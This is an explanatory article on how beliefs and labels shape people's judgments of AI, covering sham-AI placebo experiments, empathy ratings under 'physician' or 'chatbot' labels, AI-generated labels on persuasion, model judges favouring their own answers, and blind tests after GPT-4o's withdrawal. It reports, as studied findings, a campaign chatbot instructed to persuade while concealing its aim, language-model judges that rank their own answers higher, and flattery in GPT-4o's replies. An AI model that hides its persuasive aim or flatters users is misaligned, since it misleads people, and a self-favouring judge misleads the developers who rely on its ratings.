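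Their written reasons explain some of this. Of 180 statements, 91 expressed trust in AI or described it as a helper, 44 were unsure, and only 13 were hostile. One person argued that AI models improve our performance, and so "I have no doubt that this one will do the same." People seem to have relied on their existing views of AI in general. They may also have reasonably doubted that anyone would build an AI that hinders its users. Negative expectations do affect people with other technology. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment in which a description of a game's delay was enough to make players perform worse and enjoy it less.

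Even when researchers describe an AI tool without praise, participants expect it to work, so plain wording does not make them neutral.

### Turning over more cards

Belief might also change what people are willing to attempt. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted 30 people with a cap that records brain waves and analysed the results of 27. They told participants that an AI would read the recordings and play inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking during one half of a card game, and would be off during the other. No sounds were played in either half.

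Each round showed 27 cards face up for one second, then turned them over and shuffled them too fast to follow. Players could then turn over as many as they liked. Most cards added 10 or 30 points, but one or three of the 27 took away 250 or 750. The researchers measured risk-taking by how many cards a player turned over. To make the score matter, they told players that their pay depended on it, though everyone received the same rate.

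Players expected to score 480 points with the enhancement and 347 without it. They did not clearly take more risks with it: they turned over an estimated 0.8 more cards per round, with an interval from 0.4 fewer to 2 more, when they typically turned over 18 or 19. Only players who expected a large gain from the enhancement turned over noticeably more cards with it.

Villa and colleagues conclude that raised expectations are needed for extra risk-taking. But players score more points in this game by turning over more cards, so a player who planned to take more risks with the enhancement would have forecast a higher score. The forecast may have measured the plan to take more risks rather than what caused it.

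Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, a news release about the experiment, went further, reporting that the players' belief "made them take on greater risks". An experiment with 27 people and no clear average difference does not support that claim. Whether such belief increases risk-taking does deserve a larger study, because someone who trusts a useless aid could get hurt without performing any worse at the task.

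The players' belief also faded more than the paper suggests. Before the game, they rated their agreement that they would do better with the enhancement at an average of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards, the average was 4.4. The researchers tested these averages against 3 as the neutral answer, but the midpoint of the scale is 4. With so few players, an average 0.4 above the midpoint could easily be due to chance.

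### Why the results look mixed

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments are sorted by what the researchers asked. The effect appeared most reliably on questions that prompted a comparison with having no AI, especially before the task. It did not appear on questions about workload in any of the five experiments that asked them after real play. So the sham led people to expect better results but did not make the work feel easier.

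Sample size explains most of the disagreement between the experiments about measured performance. The letter experiment collected hundreds of answers from each person and found a speed gain of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The mouse experiment had only enough students to detect a medium-sized effect, roughly several times larger than that gain, so it would probably have missed a similar one. The second puzzle experiment could detect a difference in accuracy of about 3 percentage points, while the gain in the letter experiment was 0.7 points. All of these results are compatible with a real effect too small to matter in most work.

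The tasks also differed. Reading a letter that appears for a twentieth of a second depends on attention, which belief might sharpen for a few minutes. Extra effort may help less with unscrambling words, which depends more on vocabulary, or with using a mouse, which people have done for most of their lives. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity also kept the students' usability ratings steady, although the students still expected more. These explanations are guesses, and testing them would require giving the same people several tasks under the same sham.

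The samples also limit these findings. Most participants were students or paid online volunteers, and the puzzle experiments dropped anyone who misunderstood the description. Real customers might be less impressed if they only skim the packaging, or more impressed if they paid for the product.

### What a test without a sham can't separate

Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research for studies that took placebo effects into account. They found 27, and only four of them compared a working system with a sham. The usual study compares a new system with an old one or with none, and the participants know which condition they are in.

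Suppose such a study finds that people rate their performance 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale with a new assistant than without it. In the second puzzle experiment, people's ratings were higher by the same amount with an assistant that did not exist. The higher rating would therefore be no evidence that the new assistant works, though it might still work.

Belief in the AI is much less likely to explain timed results. The sham in the letter experiment changed people's speed by about 1%, far too little to account for the slowdown of METR's developers or the speed-up in the GitHub Copilot trial. At work, though, people also choose which tasks to start, how long to persist and how carefully to check an answer, and belief could affect all of these.

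Where a sham is impossible, Kosch and colleagues recommend asking people what they expect, both before and after they use the tool, and adjusting the results for their answers. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the adjustment can mislead, because people who are good at a task also have reason to expect a high score. Kloft and colleagues suggest not telling participants that AI is involved, if the study allows it.

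None of these experiments included a working AI, so they can't show whether belief makes real help more useful. A balanced placebo design would test this by also giving people a working AI and telling them it was off. Von Felten and colleagues left out a working AI because real help in one part of their experiment could have carried over into the next.

All of the sham AIs here supposedly worked behind the scenes, adjusting difficulty, pace, a cursor or the brain. A chatbot makes a poor sham because users read what it writes and would soon notice if it were useless. Studies of chatbots therefore tend to use a working model and vary what people are told about it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, a 2026 study of energy labels for AI, starts from the hypothesis that a model's advertised performance affects how satisfied people are with it.

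*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared people's opinions of language models with their performance on tasks they did with those models. Better performance was not associated with a more improved opinion of the model, but greater confidence was. A rise of one standard deviation in people's confidence in their own abilities went with a rise of 0.47 in their view of the model. Both measures come from the same people's questionnaires, so a good mood could have raised both. Still, the result fits the sham experiments, in which people's impressions changed but their scores hardly did.

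The longest sham session lasted only about 70 minutes. Kosch and colleagues say they can't tell whether high expectations would disappear with prolonged use or turn into disappointment. Belief in a useless tool might fade, as belief in an operation seems to, but a person who opens an assistant every morning renews the expectation each time. METR's trial of developers showed that experience does not always correct such expectations.

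Over months of use, people also discover a tool's mistakes, stop checking it, or lose skills they no longer practise, which can't happen in an hour. A longer sham trial would be practical for tools that work out of sight. For example, a company that claims its mouse corrects the user's movements could give half its volunteers the same mouse with the correction turned off and compare the two groups after six months.

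## How much does the name on an answer change its rating?

Researchers can measure the label effect for a chatbot without a sham by keeping the answer the same and changing only what they tell people about its author.

### Two sources and two labels

A balanced placebo design measures both the effect of the label and the effect of the real source. In a drug trial with this design, half the volunteers get the drug and half get a dummy. Researchers tell half of each group that they got the drug and the other half that they got the dummy. For AI answers, the design independently varies who wrote the answer and who raters are told wrote it.

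Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, applied the design to 65 medical questions from a public online forum, each with a reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Participants imagined being the patient and read one question with one reply. The researchers told them that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, which was true for some and false for others. The ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the analysis covered 1,454 people.

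| Average empathy rating | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| Difference between sources | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of the label. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.35 points higher under the physician label, and the physicians' replies scored 0.25 points higher, an average of 0.30. The bottom row shows the effect of the source. ChatGPT's replies scored 1.07 points higher than the physicians' under one label and 0.97 points higher under the other, an average of 1.02, so the real author affected ratings more than three times as much as the stated one.

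The 0.10 in the corner is the interaction, which is the same whether one subtracts along the column or the row. It measures how far the two effects are from adding up. If the physician label had added 0.60 points to ChatGPT's replies and nothing to the physicians', the average label effect would still be 0.30, but the interaction would be 0.60, and the average would describe neither kind of reply.

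Ruben and colleagues found no significant interaction between a reply's label and its actual author on any of their five ratings. The label changed trust ratings by 0.36 points for both ChatGPT's and physicians' replies, but it changed liking ratings by 0.41 points for ChatGPT's and 0.19 for physicians'. With only about 60 questions, the test could easily have missed a difference of that size, so the effects of label and author are at best roughly additive.

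A study that compared an openly labelled chatbot with an openly labelled physician would include only the two truthfully labelled groups, rated 3.30 and 2.58. The gap of 0.72 is the source effect minus the label effect (1.02 − 0.30), so such a study would have understated the lead of ChatGPT's text by almost a third. In the four-part sum, the source effect includes both help and presentation, and ChatGPT's replies were more structured and seemed less rushed.

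One weakness is that the researchers dropped many participants. Of the 2,484 people they recruited, they kept only those who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and correctly recalled the stated author. That left 978 people who had heard "physician" and 476 who had heard "chatbot". If the groups started out equal, the chatbot label made people much more likely to fail these checks, and the remaining groups may not be comparable. The label effect would also look smaller if any participants remembered the label but doubted it.

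### Who made people feel heard

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) also varied both the actual and the stated author, but its participants rated replies to difficult situations they had been through themselves. Either Bing Chat or another person wrote each reply. The AI's messages made participants feel more heard, but USC, the researchers' university, reported that recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

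*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by both kinds of reply when the labels were true, so the subtraction above implies that the label effect was about as large as the source effect. In Ruben's experiment, it was less than a third as large. Perhaps people care more about who answers when the problem is their own than when they imagine being a stranger on a forum.

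*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports a similar pattern in a live exchange. Across two experiments, 492 people spent 15 minutes trading increasingly personal questions and answers with a partner. They felt closer to the AI than to a human partner, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used only AI replies and varied whether they were labeled as human or AI, in nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, 725 participants were told that their partner was either an AI or another participant, then wrote about a recent emotional experience. After a 60-second wait while the partner supposedly wrote, everyone got a reply from GPT-4. Those who thought a person had written it rated it 0.34 standard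 deviations more empathetic than those who thought an AI had. The gap persisted with shorter and longer replies, different delays and another model.

Participants who got a "human" reply also rated it lower the more they suspected that AI had helped. This suggests that a label can't fully restore trust once people think AI might be involved. Some people in the "human" group were partly unblinded, which would make the measured label effect too small.

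Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with Gemini 2.5 Flash as part of a university course. The 272 people she analysed gave an average rating of 9.2 out of 10 to a reply labelled human and 8.5 to one labelled AI, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. Suspicion of AI help did not clearly lower the ratings, though her sample was much smaller than the original study's.

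Whether the label effect is a mistake on the reader's part depends on what the rating is about. "I can feel how hard that was" is partly a claim about its author. If the author has no feelings, the claim is false, and a reader who marks it down after learning the source is using relevant information. Consistent with this, Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care. In Zhao's replication, the label had a smaller, non-significant effect on how well understood people felt.

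Rubin and colleagues found that participants consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the same preference. If someone wants a person's attention, a blinded rating of the text doesn't measure everything they want.

### The same medical advice under three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short exchanges between a patient and a digital health service about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted every answer, and a physician had edited and checked it. One group read that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician had worked with an AI.

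In the first experiment, with 350 people per group, the physician label raised ratings of reliability by 0.28 standard deviations and of empathy by 0.27, compared with the AI label. It did not change how easy people found the advice to understand. The second experiment, with 410 people per group chosen to match the UK population, showed the same pattern. It also measured willingness to follow the advice, which the physician label raised by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

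A layperson who can't check medical advice has good reason to judge it partly by its author, so some caution about an AI label is sensible. But answers with the joint label were rated no higher than answers with the AI label, even though the joint label was the only accurate one of the three and, in the second experiment, stated that a licensed doctor had revised the answers. People seem to have given the doctor's check no weight, which is harder to defend than caution about AI.

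At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. When the answers were labelled as coming from a physician, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% for AI and 22.9% for a physician and AI together. These differences were not significant. Saving a link takes one click and no commitment, but it was the only behaviour the experiments measured.

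Other experiments found modest effects of this kind. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a licensed nurse than from an AI, but whether the advice agreed with their intuition mattered more. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. An "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of news headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The participants seem to have assumed no human had been involved.

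### When an AI label changes nothing

On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. If AI labels lower trust, the rule should make chatbots less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in the last week of July in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The bot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that aim. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Some saw no label, while others saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

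A test that finds no significant difference may be too weak to detect one, so the researchers used an equivalence test. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3.7 points (0.15 standard deviations) would be negligible. The adjusted estimate of the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1, well inside that limit. A similar test also found equivalence for warmth towards the chatbot. The label changed warmth by 1.35 points out of 100, and the data ruled out an effect larger than 5.2 points in either direction.

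| Experiment | What people judged | Labels compared | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Reply to a patient | Physician, chatbot | Empathy 0.30 points higher (scale 1–5) for "physician" |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Reply to their own experience | Person, AI | Empathy 0.34 standard deviations higher for "person" |
| Zhao | Reply to their own experience | Person, AI | Empathy 0.47 standard deviations higher for "person" |
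| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Medical advice | Physician, AI | Reliability 0.28 and empathy 0.27 standard deviations higher for "physician"; no change in ease of understanding |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Policy argued for in a chat | AI, no label | Persuasion differs by less than 0.15 standard deviations |

The simplest explanation for the last row is that the label added no information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of people said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen. Rubin's participants had only the researchers' word for who had replied. The British experiment is therefore good evidence about the EU rule but weak evidence about the effect of a label that tells people something new.

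That explanation doesn't cover everything. Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an American experiment in which more than 1,500 people took part and the messages were written policy arguments. Most participants believed the labels. The messages changed opinions by almost 10 percentage points, and it made no difference whether people thought an AI or a human expert had written them. The outcome measured probably matters as well, because someone can think less of a source and still be convinced by its facts. Asking whether a reply was empathetic or reliable invites people to think about its author in a way that asking for their view of a policy does not.

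A label can have a large effect on persuasion when it contains information people did not have. A third group in the British experiment saw the "AI-generated" card with the bot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and its orders to hide its purpose. Their support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups, though the bot was the same in every group. They also felt 5 points colder towards the chatbot than people who saw only the AI label. Since the card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, the experiment can't show which of them made people more resistant.

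### One AI against another

Someone choosing an assistant compares AIs labelled with a company's name, a model's name or a place on a leaderboard. An experiment in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* comes close to this situation. Researchers offered 365 British workers a choice between two models, both called GREGALE, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both were really GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. About half the participants also saw energy grades like those on household appliances, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one.

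Showing people the grades raised the share who chose a three-star model over one rated two stars higher from 4.7% to 39.3%. Among those who saw the grades, people who picked the three-star model were less satisfied than those who picked the higher-rated one (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated their model's quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Their usage was similar, with a median of 4.5 prompts against 4.

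The researchers call this a placebo effect, but the participants chose their own model, so the groups could have differed from the start. People who are less impressed by AI might be more willing to choose a three-star model and also rate any model lower. A better test would assign the star ratings at random. The energy grades were assigned at random, so the researchers could also have compared satisfaction between everyone who saw them and everyone who did not. That comparison would be fair but weak, because only about a third of the participants changed their choice. The result is suggestive, and it fits the sham experiments, where a description changed people's impressions but hardly changed what they did.

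### When the rater is a language model

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others because human review is slow and expensive. Names affect these models' ratings too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of the same ten titles. Each model then judged all the posts with no names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two ways.

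| Judge | How often it picked its own post, no names | With the true name | With a rival's name on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 45% | 26% (as "Gemini") |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (as "Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% (as "Gemini") |

The name "Gemini" lowered a post's chances with all three judges, including Gemini itself, while "Claude" raised them. The judges seem to have been responding to the names' reputations. Saraf and colleagues write that in one of the swaps the judges favoured posts they took to be their own work, but two of the figures they give, Gemini's 51% and a 54% from Claude, are for posts that carried a rival's name.

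Names shifted these votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. Voting exaggerates small differences, because a slight change of opinion can reverse the winner when two posts are close. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only ten titles, and newer models have since replaced these. The direction of the shifts is therefore a safer guide than their size.

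A judge's response to a name also depends on which model it is told it is. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two model names next to each. GPT-4o showed no clear preference when used through OpenAI's API with nothing in its instructions to identify it, pairing words in GPT's favour over Gemini's 53% of the time. Adding a line that told it it was ChatGPT raised this to 94%, while a line that told it it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

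Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed less completely, becoming roughly neutral between the two names when the researchers told it that it was GPT. Associating words with names is very different from grading an answer, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should at least check whether the instructions give the model a name.

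### Favouring one's own answers without seeing the name

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hiding names is enough to make rankings impartial. It used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the names hidden and the order shuffled.

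A model that ranks its own answers first may simply write the best answers. To rule this out, the researchers kept the answer fixed and compared judges:

**self-preference = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer**

Each of the eight models placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Removing the scoring criteria from the judges' instructions made almost no difference. The largest gap was 2.9 places, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The published averages imply that Sol placed its own answers at about 1.7 out of 8, while the other judges placed them at about 4.7.

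Claude Opus 5's self-preference of 0.97 is misleadingly low because the other judges already placed its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could not have raised itself by much more than one place. It ranked itself above 99.4% of its competitors.

The researchers then repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions, with every answer labelled with its author's name. Self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, a reduction of 0.09 (interval 0.04 to 0.15), so hiding the names had not reduced it. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to features their own answers share, such as style, formatting and ways of reasoning. GPT-5.5's preference for its own unnamed answers, in Feng and colleagues' comparison with physicians, had already pointed to this explanation.

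This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large swings that Saraf and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. If a famous name made every judge rank an answer two places higher, self-preference would not change, because the subtraction cancels any effect that all the judges share. The medical study therefore shows that names don't make models favour themselves more, but names may still affect the rankings. The study also used only true names, whereas the largest swings in the blog experiment came from false ones.

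The other judges' ratings are not a standard of truth either, and physicians had not finished their own blinded review of the answers. Perhaps Sol's ratings are right for some answers that the other seven rate too low. But that can't be the explanation for every model, because each one rated its own answers higher than the others did.

Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Evaluators could also easily ignore each model's ranking of its own answers. Based on the published averages, this would move GPT-5.6 Sol from fourth place to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. It would not remove a preference shared by two models from the same company. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though that figure includes each model's preference for itself.

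## Which assistant do people prefer when the names are hidden?

Websites that rank AI assistants also use blind pairwise comparison, in which a voter sees answers from two unnamed systems and picks the better one. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which university researchers opened in April 2023.

### From a prompt to a rating

A visitor to the Chatbot Arena website types any prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one, declares a tie or chooses "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparison over scores because it is hard to get thousands of strangers to follow one grading standard.

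A vote cast after the names appear does not affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site draws a new pair of models after each vote, even within the same chat. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena keeps those votes for research only. Visitors might learn a name by asking a model who made it, so Chiang and colleagues removed conversations that contained words such as "GPT", "Claude" or "OpenAI".

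To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths affects who wins:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(strength of B − strength of A))**

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half chance of winning. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. Under this formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if no visitor ever saw A and C together. This lets a site rank many models without testing every pair.

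Rating sites usually put the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

**rating gap = 400 × log10(A's wins / B's wins)**

| A's share of decided votes | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 52.7% | 19 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 69% | 141 |
| 78% | 220 |
| 91% | 400 |

Small differences in rating take many votes to measure. Companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names, and Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it treats those models' ratings as stable. Even after 1,000 decided votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating is still uncertain by about 22 points either way.

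A vote for A over B doesn't show that either answer was good, but votes for "both are bad" give some evidence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to investigate the common complaint that assistants get worse over time. They analysed 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat throughout 2024.

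The same voters judged more harshly over time, though the data identify voters only by network address, which several people can share. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI improved. If so, an assistant that never changed would seem to get worse. Comparing two models side by side avoids this problem, so it is a better test of whether a new model is worse than the old one.

### The protest over GPT-4o

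On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users said the new model was worse, and complaints soon filled Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and had a warmth that "felt... human". Other users had lost a tool their work depended on. By 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

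Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, classified 150 public posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Emotional attachment was the main theme in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts and 29 of the 76 English ones. Only six of the 150 posts mainly compared how well the two models worked. Over 90% of the posts came from X, and Naito found them by searching for terms such as "4o". They therefore show what the protesters felt, but not how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users agreed.

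### Surge AI's double-blind test

Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and training data to AI developers, compared GPT-4o with the chat version of GPT-5 using 490 paid raters and 850 conversations. The raters wrote their own prompts on personal topics, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. The test excluded science and advanced reasoning, so it concentrated on the kind of use the protesters said they missed. Both models answered under the labels "Model A" and "Model B", which switched at random between conversations. Raters assessed each model on 13 points, gave written reasons and said which answer was better overall. They spent 750 hours in total, or about 53 minutes per conversation.

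GPT-4o won 48% of the comparisons, GPT-5 won 43%, and 9% were ties. Surge AI's article first says that raters "slightly preferred" GPT-4o, but its conclusion calls the same result "a clear preference". A few steps of arithmetic show which description is right:

1. Without the ties, about 774 decided votes remain. GPT-4o won 48 / 91 = 52.7% of them.
2. The rating gap is 400 × log10(48 / 43), or about 19 points.
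3. If raters had no preference, GPT-4o's share would vary around 50% by chance, with a standard error of √(0.25 / 774), or 1.8 percentage points.
4. The observed share is 2.7 points above 50%, which is 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a lead at least this large, for one model or the other, about one time in eight.

The 95% interval for GPT-4o's share runs from 49% to 56%, so the data are compatible with a tiny lead for GPT-5 or a modest one for GPT-4o. The published percentages are rounded, but even the rounding most favourable to GPT-4o would give it a lead of only 1.8 standard errors.

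This calculation also treats every vote as independent, although 490 people produced the 850 conversations, so some voted more than once. If each rater always chose the same model, the test would contain at most about 446 independent decided votes, and the lead would shrink to 1.2 standard errors. The true figure is probably between 1.2 and the one calculated above.

"Slightly preferred" therefore fairly describes these raters, but the test doesn't establish "a clear preference" among people in general. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 52.7%, Surge AI would have needed about 2,600 decided votes, more than three times as many as it had. The company says it paid for the study itself and that no AI lab was involved, but it sells human testing, so it benefits if human testers appear to find a loss that other tests missed.

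The test is more informative about a large difference than a small one. If the true preference rate for GPT-4o in personal conversation were 60%, a result as low as 52.7% would have been very unlikely. Raters noticed differences in manner, complaining of flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, but they showed no large overall preference.

### A blind test for everyone

In the same month, an anonymous developer who posts as @flowersslop put a blind test online. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the test showed pairs of answers to the same prompts, on subjects from creative writing to technical problems. Users chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the answer they preferred in each and then learned which model they had favoured.

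The developer had instructed both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it would be "too easy to see which one is which". This helped keep the comparison blind, but it also removed things people might have liked, such as GPT-4o's long replies.

VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of users who posted their results had preferred GPT-5, while a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o. These posts are weak evidence about users in general, because nobody knows how many people took the test without posting. Someone who had complained about GPT-5 and then chose it in the blind test may be more likely to post than someone whose result was unsurprising.

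Individual results are also noisy. A person who chooses at random in five rounds has a 37.5% chance of a 4–1 or 5–0 result, which looks like a strong preference. In 20 rounds, a result at least as lopsided as 16–4 would happen by chance only about once in 85 attempts. The website would have been much more useful if the developer had published all the votes, including those from people who never posted.

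Both tests used the chat version of GPT-5, but ChatGPT also had a slower reasoning version and switched between them automatically. Some protesters suspected that this system was sending their questions to weaker models. Blind voters rated the two versions very differently in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, another ranking built on comparisons by users. After an adjustment for style, the chat version tied for first among 22 entries, while the reasoning version came 14th on its lowest effort setting, 19th on medium and 21st on high.

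Scale AI, which sells training data, suspected that the reasoning version had done badly because Showdown collects votes during ordinary conversations. It asked annotators to write prompts to test the models, and the reasoning version still lost most of its decided comparisons against 11 of 12 opponents. Some complaints about GPT-5 may have been about answers that neither of the August tests sampled. OpenAI designed the reasoning version partly for programming and for tasks it carries out through other software, and a chat test doesn't measure those well.

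### What an average can hide

Most of the advantage that protesters claimed for GPT-4o did not appear in the average blind vote, but they may still have been right about their own preferences. The Bradley–Terry model gives each assistant a single strength, so two assistants can have equal ratings because everyone is indifferent or because two equally large groups strongly disagree.

A small group of devoted users would hardly affect the average. Suppose 5% of people prefer GPT-4o in 19 out of 20 comparisons and everyone else chooses at random. GPT-4o would then win about 52% of the votes, almost the same as in Surge AI's test. But 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 35 million people, enough to post a large number of complaints online. Surge AI could look for such a group by checking whether raters who judged several conversations kept choosing the same model.

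Even devoted users of GPT-4o might not prefer it in tests like these, because what they miss may take longer to appear. One user, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, relied on it for creative collaboration, roleplay and "other long-form, high-context interactions". A comparison based on a single prompt can't easily show how well an assistant remembers a story's characters after months of work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that 402 expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar. Other users described learning the model's quirks and building their work around its output, and they lost that effort when it disappeared.

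A blind test also leaves out reasons for choosing a product that are unrelated to its answers. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), ChatGPT's users said its interface and its fit with their work were more important reasons for choosing it than better output. Claude's users rated its interface and speed lower than ChatGPT's users rated ChatGPT's. Someone could therefore prefer Claude's answers in every blind comparison and still sensibly keep using ChatGPT.

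Despite these objections, a blind test can still check some complaints, such as that GPT-5 writes worse emails or gives worse advice on a single question. The complaint that a familiar companion has gone is different, since the companion's value may depend on the shared history. A fair test of that would have to let people use each model, unnamed, for weeks, with the same saved conversations available to both.

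### How much is an unnamed model worth?

A vote records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Surge AI's raters could call an answer "much better" or "slightly better", but both count as one win in the 48% and 43% figures. Asking people to pay is one way to measure the strength of a preference.

Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, showed 117 Americans answers from four models, labelled A to D. The three prompts asked for a beginner's explanation of opportunity cost, an email requesting a meeting with a manager, and help choosing between two long trips. Participants rated the answers, picked one model and bid for access to it using a bonus of up to $15.

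The bidding method is designed to make people state what access to the model is worth to them. A computer draws a price at random between $0 and $15. Anyone who bid at least that much buys at the drawn price, and everyone else keeps their money. If access is worth $6 to you, your best bid is $6. If you bid $9 and the price is $8, you pay $2 too much. If you bid $4 and the price is $5, you miss the chance to buy access for $1 less than it is worth to you.

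| Model behind the label | Share who chose it | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 35.0% | $6.50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 30.8% | $8.10 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 17.1% | $5.90 |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 17.1% | $5.50 |

If all four models were equally attractive, shares this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 studies. So people had preferences without seeing a brand. But they all saw the same 12 texts, three from each model, and a model could do well because one of its three answers happened to be good. Karim also told some participants to choose the most beautiful output and others to choose a model for their own use, so the shares combine answers to two different questions.

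The bids are much weaker evidence. Karim never carried out the purchases and accepts that the bids are hypothetical or nearly so. They varied widely, with a standard deviation of $4.21, and about 13% of participants bid nothing. The largest difference between two models, $2.60 between Grok and ChatGPT, is a little over two standard errors, but the largest of six pairwise differences will often look meaningful by chance.

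Karim's main result is that people who rated a text's style more highly did not bid significantly more. Each extra point on his seven-point measure of style went with a bid 52 cents higher, with a standard error of 65 cents. He concludes that people see good style as a basic expectation and won't pay more for it. The data do not establish this, because the interval around that estimate runs from 76 cents less to $1.79 more per point, and $1.79 would be a large premium on an average bid of $6.70.

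He also reports a "brand premium" for ChatGPT, because people who chose it bid $3.77 more for each extra point of style. This result comes from 20 people and is one of four such tests, so it could easily be a fluke. The name is also odd because these people never saw the brand.

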